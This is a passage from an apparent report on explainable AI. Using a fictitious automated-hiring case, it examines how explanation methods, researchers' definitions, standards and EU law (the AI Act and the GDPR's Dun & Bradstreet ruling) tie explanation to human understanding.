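# Human understanding as the aim of explaining AI systems

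## What is explained, to whom, and by what means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that looks for ways to explain what AI systems do. These systems sort job applications, grant or refuse loans, read medical scans, and write text and code. Most are built with machine learning, in which developers write a training procedure instead of rules for the task. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the system's outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting system often works well, although nobody can say in detail why. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have written extensively about how to explain such systems, mostly with the expectation that a good explanation improves a person's understanding of the system.

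### Why an open model can still be opaque

Sometimes people fail to understand a system because its owner keeps it secret, and sometimes because it is complex. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) distinguish these two causes, following the computer scientist Ed Felten, in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the XAI programme of the American military research agency DARPA. A company can end the secrecy by publishing its code and weights, but the system remains complex. Boge points out in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that anyone with enough time can usually look up a model's algorithm and its overall mathematical form, yet people still call such models black boxes.

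The code specifies how a model is trained and contains little else of interest. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". What the model has learned is in its weights, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, were already considering millions of interdependent variables. Examining the network's units (its "neurons") one at a time doesn't help much either, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that even a plain weighted sum becomes incomprehensible once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, although the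 user can inspect every weight.

The term *epistemically opaque* comes from philosophical work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person or other knower X at a given time if and only if there is at least one epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all such elements. Humphreys argues that simulations are opaque to humans in this way because they run so fast and through so many steps that no person or group can reproduce them in practice.

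Without the word "relevant", nearly everything would count as opaque to nearly everyone. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to write down. He adds that relevance depends on the kind of process. Boge suggests that for machine learning the relevant elements should include whatever an agent needs to understand the model and whatever justifies trust in its outputs. Here, a system is opaque to a person who does not know the elements of its working that matter for that person's question. The same model may therefore be opaque to a customer but clear enough to its developer. With large language models, though, the developer is not much better off. An essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes that neither end users nor engineers can currently survey, in real time, the steps that lead to an output.

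*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) holds that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the agent's limitations at all. That may be right, but how opaque a system is to a particular person still matters for explanation, because an explanation is always given to somebody.

### The parts of an explanation

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) illustrates the parts of an explanation with a smart coffee machine. A resident orders coffee but gets none, and an app on the resident's phone later gives the reason. The app is the *explainer*, the resident is the *explainee*, and the machine's failure is the *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining. The explainer passes information to the explainee. The paper also includes a context and a goal, such as the resident's satisfaction or trust.

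The explainer can be separate from the system, as the app and the coffee machine show. *Explainability* is therefore the capacity of a system, or of tools that people apply to it, to supply explanations; many authors call this interpretability. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) also allows a human expert as explainer. It treats a system as explainable only with respect to some explanandum and some group of people, much as Humphreys treats opacity as relative. A system is not explainable to a group if an explanation exists in theory but nobody can produce it for them. With AI systems, the explanandum may be one output, the system's general behaviour, or its inner workings, and explaining one can leave the others no better understood.

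### April's application

Baum and colleagues (2022) imagine a company whose automated hiring system ranks an applicant called April last and excludes her, perhaps because she is a Black woman. Nobody is in a position to answer for the decision. Boge retells the case, and Speith and colleagues (2024) also use it, with a hiring manager who works from the system's ranking. The version below adapts theirs, and all its numbers are fictitious.

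The system takes marks out of 100 for education, experience and a test, and computes

score = 0.5 × education + 0.3 × experience + 0.2 × test.

A career gap of over 12 months subtracts 15 points, unless the test mark is at least 80. An applicant needs 60 points for an interview. April scored 70 for education, 60 for experience and 75 for the test, and she has a career gap of over 12 months. Her weighted marks add up to 35 + 18 + 15 = 68, but the gap reduces her total to 53, so the system rejects her.

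Real systems that need explaining are seldom this simple. But this formula is short enough that a reader can check any explanation against it, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network. The system is still opaque to April if she has never heard of the rule about gaps.

### Four kinds of explanation

A **feature attribution** states how much each input contributed to an output. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. April would learn from an attribution that the gap lowered her score by 15 points. That is correct, but another method could divide the loss differently, because the penalty required both the gap and a test mark below 80. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on averaging each fact's effect over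 the different orders in which the facts could be considered. An applicant with the same education and experience as April, but with no gap and a test mark of 80, gets 69 points, 16 more than she does. Averaging attributes 7.5 of those 16 points to the gap and 8.5 to the test. Barez and colleagues report that attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction. They also note that all these methods share a limit, since a list of influential inputs does not show how the model uses them.

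A **surrogate model** is a simpler model that approximates the system and is shown to the explainee in its place. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds one around a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of the case, such as a text with some words removed, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the case. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L measures how far *g* departs from the real model *f* in the neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. Reducing one term often increases the other, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also notes that surrogates that fit more closely are often harder to read. LIME displays its surrogate as a list of weighted features, so its output is also a feature attribution.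 A surrogate for the hiring system might consist of the weighted sum and the rule "every long gap costs 15". This surrogate has perfect *fidelity* for April, and for everyone with a test mark below 80, meaning that it matches what the system does, but it is wrong for an applicant with a long gap and a test mark of 85.

A **counterfactual explanation** states what change in the input would have changed the output. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, you are told that the bank refused you a loan because you earn £30,000 a year and would have agreed if you earned £45,000. Their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but they recommend offering several, because people can change only some facts about themselves. April would learn that with a test mark of 80 she would have had 69 points and an interview. She would also have had an interview without the gap, or with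 84 for education, but she can hardly undo the gap, and five more marks on a test look easier to gain than fourteen on education. One can find counterfactuals by trying different inputs, without seeing the system's inner logic. Wachter and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a company can explain a decision without revealing its algorithm.

**The tracing of internal mechanisms**, which its practitioners call mechanistic interpretability, involves looking for the information a network represents and working out which components pass it on to which others. Researchers then switch a component off, or replace its activity with activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Barez and colleagues use the word "mechanistic" only for work that both examines the internals and tests causal claims by intervening on them. In the hiring system, tracing would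 end at the line of code with the gap rule and its exception. A neural network has no such line, and researchers may find one pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most current methods also explain only a single token (a word or part of a word) of a longer answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), which places this research within explainable AI, lists as an open challenge the limits of what humans can comprehend when a network spreads its representations over many components.

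Feature attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals are usually *post hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces them for a finished system without changing it.

### Who is asking

April is not the only person with a question about the hiring system. The hiring manager, who must use the ranking to decide whom to invite, wants to know how the system treats applicants in general and when to overrule it. The developer wants to know whether the program works as intended and, if not, what to change. An auditor might ask whether the gap rule falls more heavily on some group, such as women who have taken parental leave. No explanation of April's rejection can answer the auditor's question, because it concerns the results of many applicants.

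Researchers have drawn up longer lists. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes, among other roles, those who create a system, examine it, operate it, or live with its decisions. Langer and colleagues list developers, users, deployers and affected parties, a scheme that *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) compares with the categories of the EU's AI Act. Another approach starts from the questions people ask. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) reports that researchers interviewed 20 designers and collected more than 50 questions that users put to 16 applications. April's questions fall under two of the headings, "why not" a different result and how to get that result. A description of the system's internals may not help to answer others, such as those about its overall performance.

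These people can want incompatible things. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality and accountability that regulators and auditors look for may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. Explanations also have not always gone to the people affected by a decision. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found in interviews about actual practice that explanations of single outputs went mostly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. That finding is seven years old and may no longer hold, but an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows how such explanations can help engineers. They describe a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that for one post it had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to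 do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### The claim and its parts

According to the philosopher Andrés Páez, whom Boge quotes, the purpose of explaining a model or a decision is to make it understandable to its stakeholders. More generally, the claim is that explanations of AI systems are meant to increase human understanding. It has three parts, and one can accept some without the others.

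Explanations may not always need to aim at understanding. Suppose April learns only that a test mark of 80 would have got her the interview. She can retake the test, score 80 and get in without finding out why five marks made so large a difference. If she wanted only the interview, it is unclear what more an explanation should have done for her. What counts as understanding also needs to be explained. Given the surrogate's rule, April might well feel that she understood the system, but she would then give bad advice to a friend with a long gap and 85 on the test. Finally, the understanding may not need to be human. The company could instead pass its explanations to a second AI system that checks thousands of rejections for unfair treatment, and the checks could conceivably succeed even if no person had followed any of them.

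## How researchers' definitions tie explanation to understanding

Suppose the company sends April an explanation and she understands nothing after reading it. Whether the company has explained her rejection depends partly on what "explanation" means. Many researchers have defined "explanation", "explainability" and "interpretability", and most of them mention understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto by 19 researchers including Páez, gives understanding as the main goal of explanations. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) counted words in the definitions they found in 100 articles that report user studies. Among the words that state a purpose, "understand" was the most common in definitions of XAI (15 occurrences), explainability (9) and explanation (7).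 These counts don't show whether researchers think an explanation must produce understanding or only hope that it will.

### Four ways to mention understanding

Many of the most careful definitions come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system must do before anyone builds it. Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed one in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), and Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) developed it further. Bersani and colleagues (2023) and Schwammberger and colleagues (2024) proposed others, and in August 2026 Leue and colleagues tried to unify them all. The table below gives these definitions as Leue and colleagues restate them.

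*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) defines explainability by its result. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) compares five common terms and concludes that understandability is the most essential concept in the field, because the other terms depend on it. It also quotes the goal of DARPA's XAI programme, as David Gunning formulated it.

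| Work | What it defines | Wording | Relation to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | explanation | "makes any representative" of the target group understand | must produce it |
| Sokol and Flach | explainability | "insights that lead to understanding" | must produce it |
| Chazette's doctoral thesis (2023) | explanation | "contributes to" the addressee's understanding | must contribute to it |
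| Leue and colleagues | explanation | "contributes to" a representative's understanding | must contribute to it |
| Chazette and colleagues | explainable system | information that enables an addressee "to understand" | must be able to produce it |
| Schwammberger and colleagues | explanation | makes the explanandum "understandable by a target group" | must be able to produce it |
| Bersani and colleagues | explanation | makes the explanandum "interpretable by a target group" | must be able to produce it |
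| DARPA's programme | XAI | "enables human users to understand" | must be able to produce it |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | explainable AI | "clear or easy to understand" | must be able to produce it |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | interpretability | "meaning in understandable terms to a human" | must be in understandable terms |

Some of these definitions are hard to place. Bersani and colleagues' definition, for instance, also belongs in the last row if they use "interpretable" in that row's sense.

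If an explanation must produce understanding, there are no failed explanations. A message that leaves April as puzzled as before was never an explanation for her, however accurate it was. Bohlender and Köhl accept this consequence in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, a forerunner of the definition by Köhl and colleagues. They speak of "alleged explanations" and want designers to make sure that these make the target group understand. This makes "explanations increase understanding" true by definition. If people learned nothing from LIME's output in an experiment, that could not count against the claim, because the output would not have been an explanation. To learn from experiments, someone who uses this definition must ask how often XAI methods produce explanations at all.

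Leue and colleagues require only that an explanation contribute to understanding. They regard explaining as a social process in which information passes back and forth until it satisfies the need, which one piece of information seldom does alone. April might first learn her score, then the rule about gaps, then the exception to the rule. Each message would be an explanation, although she needs all of them to work out why she got 53 and how a better test mark would have helped. The definition sets no threshold for how much an explanation must contribute, so almost any true sentence about the hiring system would count, because it would add something to April's understanding of it.

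The same paper later tightens the definition, requiring that the information be provably correct and contribute "measurably". It concedes that an explanation need not meet these further requirements, but adds them because explanations based on false information are undesirable. That is a good reason to want correct explanations, but a weaker reason to deny that incorrect ones are explanations.

If an explanation need only be *able* to produce understanding, it can qualify even if the person it is meant for never reads it. The company could test its message on a sample of applicants and, if they understood it, call it an explanation for everyone like them. But whether a message can produce understanding always depends on conditions, such as how much time the applicant has and whether she may ask a friend who programs. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* allows for such conditions,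 and notes that one may be able to explain a complicated matter in one context but not in another where time is short.

The definition of explainable AI by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues is also ambiguous about whether an explanation has to work. A system is explainable if it gives its audience reasons or details "to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". This could mean that the details must succeed in doing so, or only that they must be intended to, in which case a system would still count as explainable if its explanation failed. DARPA's wording is clearer on this point, but it lists understanding alongside appropriate trust and effective management without saying whether people need to understand a system in order to trust it appropriately and manage it effectively. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues object that the list leaves out other purposes, such as fairness and causality.

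The least demanding requirement concerns only the form of the information. The company could check whether a message is in understandable terms by looking at its length and vocabulary, without consulting any applicants. "Your score was 53 and you needed 60" passes easily, but it doesn't answer April's question about why she scored 53.

### Hard cases

Suppose the company emails April the complete scoring formula and she never opens the email. If an explanation only has to be in understandable terms, or able to produce understanding, the email is an explanation. It may also be one under Bohlender and Köhl's definition, which looked stricter. They say something is an explanation if and only if "the processing of" it by any representative member of the target group makes that member understand. They probably mean that such a person would understand the email if they read it, since they discuss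 which people are *able* to process a text. If they instead mean that someone must actually have processed it, the unopened email doesn't count as an explanation.

The tightened definition of Leue and colleagues requires less understanding, but is harder for the email to meet. It requires a measured contribution to understanding, and the email has contributed nothing to April's. Leue and colleagues could reply that a measurement on other applicants is enough, in which case the email would only need to be capable of contributing to understanding. Sokol and Flach define explainability as a process that brings about understanding in a chosen group, and no such process has taken place in April's case.

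Bohlender and Köhl use "representative" in the phrase "any representative" to mean someone with the background knowledge and abilities characteristic of the group. They chose the word so that one person's difficulties would not disqualify an explanation that works for the group. In their example, a map that explains the matter to average drivers is still an explanation even if a driver unused to maps struggles with it. Likewise, if the company sends the gap rule to 200 rejected applicants and one of them misreads "unless" as "if", that mistake does not ruin the explanation for the other 199.

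This shifts the difficulty to deciding who is representative. Bohlender and Köhl give the example of a spoken explanation, which a deaf person cannot process. They write that whether it still counts as an explanation for the group depends on whether someone must be able to hear to represent the group. The definition therefore allows a company whose message confused forty applicants to describe its target group afterwards as "applicants who read conditional sentences carefully", which would make the message an explanation again. The definition is testable only if someone fixes the group before checking who understood.

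The third case is a complete printout of a model's weights. If explaining were just a matter of handing over information, the printout would explain everything, because it leaves nothing out. Bohlender and Köhl discuss a similar case, in which a car's navigation system leads the driver off the freeway and back on at the next entrance because it has received a radio message about an accident. The system's message log contains this fact, but in a form that only an engineer can use. The log explains nothing to the average driver, while a small accident symbol on the map might be enough. With a large neural network, even engineers can't read the behaviour off the weights. The printout therefore fails if an explanation must produce understanding, or even if it must only be able to produce it, at least in the time people have. It also fails if an explanation must be in understandable terms, unless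 numbers count as understandable because people can read digits.

A printout might still count as a contribution, because a specialist could learn from it how many layers the network has and so understand the network slightly better. Leue and colleagues could answer that a contribution must improve understanding of the particular explanandum, and knowing the number of layers doesn't help anyone understand why the model rejected this applicant. This answer works only if someone has stated the explanandum precisely.

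For the hiring system, by contrast, the printout is a few lines long and explains fairly well. Sokol and Flach make the same point with decision trees, models that reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. A reader with some background can follow a drawing of a small tree. As the tree grows, the drawing remains just as complete, but many people can no longer reason about it, and it loses its power to explain. They suggest letting an algorithm do part of the reasoning. It could search the tree for a similar case with a different result and show the explainee only the difference. The explainee would then understand more from much less information than the full drawing contains.

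### Definitions that leave understanding out

Some researchers define explanation or explainability without requiring understanding. Sokol and Flach cite Biran and McKeown, who describe an explanation as "giving a reason for a prediction", and Papenmeier and colleagues, who describe explanations as the mechanisms by which a system communicates information about its inner workings to the user. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) defines explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining", and doesn't specify what explaining has to achieve. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) defines explainability as the ability of software to be explained to its stakeholders. The paper adds that developers usually implement explanations to improve users' understanding, but it doesn't make that goal part of the definition.

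*Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021), a survey of 58 papers that are mostly surveys themselves, distinguishes explainability from interpretability. Explainability provides a targeted audience with insights "to fulfill a need", such as justifying a decision, improving the model or discovering new knowledge. Interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about its field. A feature attribution could therefore score high on one and low on the other.

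Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) explicitly separate explanation from understanding. For them, an explanation remains an explanation even if nobody understands it. Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model of 1948, which *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* names as the first theory of explanation, shows how this could be so. In that model, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. April's rejection, for example, follows from her marks and the scoring rule, which give her a score of 53, below the required 60. The deduction is valid whether or not anyone follows it. Philosophers have since found serious faults in the model, and the survey classes all the later theories it considers, except causal realism, as pragmatic, meaning roughly that they take an explanation to depend on the people and circumstances involved.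 The view that an explanation can do without an audience therefore has a respectable history, but the survey's list suggests that it is a minority view.

Another definition replaces understanding with knowledge. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber build a formal logic in which an observation is explainable to agents if they know why it occurs. The logic combines counterfactual statements, statements about time, and an operator for what an agent knows. In logics of this kind, an agent knows something, roughly, if it holds in every situation consistent with the agent's observations. This makes it possible to specify the requirement exactly and verify whether a system meets it. Sokol and Flach would reject this substitution because they hold that people can have knowledge without understanding. For example, a student who has memorised a textbook may pass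 the exam but be unable to solve a related problem that isn't in the book.

Despite this dissent, Saeed and Omlin care whether people understand an explanation. Under the heading of interpretability, they ask whether it makes sense to its audience and whether the audience can reason with it to support a decision. But they do not require this for something to count as an explanation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether understanding is part of what the word "explanation" means or one of the things people want from an explanation.

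The dissenters seem to have the better case on that narrower question. If the definition of an explanation doesn't include understanding, one can ask whether explanations increase understanding, and the answer may be no. One can also tell a company that its explanation was useless, rather than that it gave none. In this report, an explanation is therefore information that somebody offers in answer to a question about an AI system, whether or not anyone understands the system better afterwards. But the dissenters still need another way to distinguish an explanation from a collection of data. "Fulfilling a need" may not be enough, because people seem to fulfil most of the needs that Saeed and Omlin list by coming to understand something.

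### Whether the agreement is more than verbal

Practitioners do not use the words uniformly either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 natural language processing specialists from companies and universities. Seven thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with its inner workings. The practitioners' usage was simpler and more consistent than the researchers', though Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. The interviewees who separated the two words seem to have disagreed little about understanding. They spoke of understanding why a model made a prediction, or of understanding the model itself, so they used the two words for different things to be explained.

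Researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability in several incompatible ways. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, what the model does to clarify how it works. Sokol and Flach report that Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that provide their own explanations and objects to using it for approximations of a black box. By her usage, the surrogate that LIME builds does not make the original model interpretable. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms that authors often use interchangeably, and they find circular definitions, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it".

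Most of these definitions lead back to "understand", and most go no further. Bohlender and Köhl admit that they have shifted the elusiveness from explanation to understanding, but argue that understanding is more tangible, because computer scientists have an intuition of what it means to understand a system and psychologists study understanding in other people. That may be so, but they also hold that when the target group is "us", we are the authority on what makes us understand, and that merely thinking one understands is not enough. It is hard to see how an intuition could settle cases where people think they understand but do not.

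The few researchers who define understanding differ considerably. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 50 surveys, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) describe it as the human ability to recognise correlations and the context of a problem, and call it a necessary precondition for explanations. They also define explaining as allowing a human to understand a model and its purpose, so understanding comes both before and after the explanation. Perhaps they use the same word for two things, a grasp of the problem beforehand and a grasp of the model afterwards. Leue and colleagues note that understanding has no uniform definition and borrow one from Speith and colleagues (2024), in which a person understands an explanandum if and only if the person has "one or several understanding-related abilities". This is a low threshold, because a single ability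 is enough and some of the abilities belong to a cluster that involves only recognising content.

Even authors who seem to agree can disagree about a simple case. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, and they include *simulatable* models, which a person can work through step by step. Sokol and Flach deny that working through the steps implies understanding. April could use the hiring formula to calculate anyone's score by hand without knowing why a test mark of 80 cancels the penalty for a gap. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would presumably say that she understands how the model works, but Sokol and Flach would want to question her further. They suggest dialogues in which a machine tests the person receiving an explanation, much as a teacher tests a pupil.

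The number of concurring definitions also overstates the agreement, because many of them share authors. Speith co-wrote the 2019 and 2021 definitions and the manifesto by Longo and colleagues. Del Ser and Herrera co-wrote that manifesto and the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Schwammberger co-wrote the 2024 definition and the 2026 paper that unifies it with the rest. Researchers who develop each other's work can be expected to use the same words, but ten definitions from overlapping groups are weaker evidence of a consensus than ten reached separately.

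Most of these researchers agree that an explanation is *for* somebody, that the person's background knowledge decides what will help, and that handing over information is not enough. These points have practical consequences, and they rule out the printout of the weights as an explanation. The researchers agree much less on what the person should gain. Suppose April learns only that a test mark of 80 would have got her an interview. She can read the message and say what it means, so she has at least one of the abilities that Leue and colleagues accept as understanding. She lacks what Schwalbe and Finzel call mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how something works, because she has not heard of the gap rule. If a friend with no career gap asks whether five more marks on the test would lift his score by 16 points too, April will probably say yes, but the true figure is one point. She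 has therefore not understood the system by the standard of Sokol and Flach, who require understanding to carry over to new cases.

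## What standards and laws require people to understand

Companies don't have to follow researchers' definitions of explanation, so standards bodies and lawmakers have more influence on what April is likely to receive. They too expect explanations to help people understand. Much of what they have written is voluntary or not yet in force, but April could already demand an explanation under EU data protection law if it applies to the company.

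### Definitions in standards and principles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish technical standards, which companies mostly follow voluntarily. Their standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results "in a way that humans can understand". The trade body ITI repeated that wording in advice to policymakers the same year. A later document on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), defines it as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

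The 2022 definition concerns how the system expresses the factors, and it refers to humans in general. The explanation "Your three marks and your career gap determined your score" would probably meet it. The 2025 definition requires a particular audience to be able to comprehend the reasons. It is less certain that April could do so from that explanation, because it leaves out how much the gap lowered her score and the fact that a better test mark would have cancelled the penalty.

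The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 also defines an explanation as the result of expressing a "rationale" or a "justification" in a way that humans can understand. A rationale identifies causes of the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient for making that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose April also lacks a licence that the job requires, but the system never checks licences. The missing licence would justify rejecting her, so a clear message about it would be an explanation under the draft, even though the system rejected her for other reasons.

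The AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, are not legally binding. Under *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who build and run AI systems should foster a general understanding of them, including their capabilities and limitations. "Where feasible and useful", they should also give plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output, so that the people affected can understand it. A separate clause covers information that enables people to challenge an output that harms them.

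The words "where feasible and useful" are an important qualification. In its commentary, the OECD warns that requiring explainability can burden small companies and make a system less accurate, because developers may have to reduce the variables to a number that people can follow. The OECD doesn't generally expect companies to publish source code, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. It suggests, among other things, explaining why a similar-looking case had a different outcome. For April, that case could be an applicant with the same marks and no gap.

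### NIST's four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes four requirements for explainable systems, separating questions that many definitions combine. The *explanation* principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The *meaningful* principle requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation. *Explanation accuracy* requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system produced its output. *Knowledge limits* requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident. A bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

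The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so an explanation still counts as one even if it is wrong or nobody can follow it. People can therefore say exactly what is wrong with a bad explanation. If the company sends April its source code, she has an accurate explanation that may mean nothing to her. If it tells her that she lives too far from the office, she understands the explanation, but it is false, because the system has no data on where she lives. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. The company could describe the gap rule correctly even if the rule is a bad way to choose employees.

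The requirements can conflict, because a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most readers, while a short one may leave out much of the process. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which doesn't explain why forecasters issued it but is short enough for a wide audience to understand and act on quickly. They therefore allow the required level of detail to vary with the audience and purpose.

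The principles set out by Phillips and colleagues are ambiguous about whether the recipient must actually understand an explanation. In their summary, they require explanations that are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)", but in the fuller discussion they write that a system meets the requirement if the recipient "understands" the explanation. A clear explanation that the recipient misreads might therefore meet only the summary's version of the requirement.

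### The AI Act

The main duties of this kind in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit assessment. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, who uses it. If the company bought its hiring system from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the company is the deployer. The table also includes the relevant right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

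| Provision | Who should understand | What | For what purpose | Applies to hiring systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | the deployer | the system's outputs | to use them appropriately | from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | the people who oversee the system | its capacities and limitations, and its outputs | to notice faults and to override or stop the system | from 2 December 2027 |
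| AI Act, Article 86 | a person whom a decision adversely affects | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | to exercise their rights | unclear |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | a person subject to an automated decision | the logic involved and the consequences | to express a view and contest the decision | since 2018 |

These provisions require different amounts of understanding, even for the same hiring system. To interpret April's score of 53, the hiring manager may need to know only that the scale runs to 100 and that applicants need 60 points for an interview. Overseeing the system requires more, because an overseer who understands its limitations would know that it penalises every employment gap of over 12 months, whatever the cause, and could look again at applicants who had taken parental leave. Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to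 rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to explain the system's inner workings. April could learn, for example, that the manager invited everyone with 60 points without reading the other applications, and that she fell short because of her gap. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers by Agent Liability EU, points out that the right also covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

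Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, and the obligations for Annex III systems now take effect on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists recruitment among the affected uses and attributes the delay to technical standards and official guidelines that are not ready. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2, so they do not yet apply.

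It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which is postponed. A company could argue that until those rules apply, there is no high-risk system for April to ask about. She would be unwise to rely on Article 86 until a court or regulator settles this. Some disclosure duties did start in August 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports, but they concern matters such as deepfakes and emotion recognition and don't entitle April to reasons for her rejection.

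### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disputed whether this was a right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR calls it that only in a recital, a part of the preamble that is not binding in itself. The Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in February 2025 that it was, in case C-203/22. The case also shows that a company may try to disclose very little.

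In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that it had a trade secret to protect and did not have to add to what it had already told her, including her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court found that CK could not understand from this information how the agency had arrived at the score. The information also indicated that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

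CK tried to have the ruling enforced, but the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already told her enough. She then went to the city's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the result. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

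The CJEU began with the word "meaningful". In some language versions of the GDPR, the corresponding word means useful or relevant, while in others it stresses the importance of the information. The English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot fully use those rights. A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form.

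Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The CJEU added that the complexity of the processing does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. That is stricter than the OECD's principle, which makes an exception for explanations that are not feasible. But the CJEU suggested that a fairly modest explanation could be enough for profiling like CK's. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

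The agency also could not refuse simply by citing trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret.

### What April could demand

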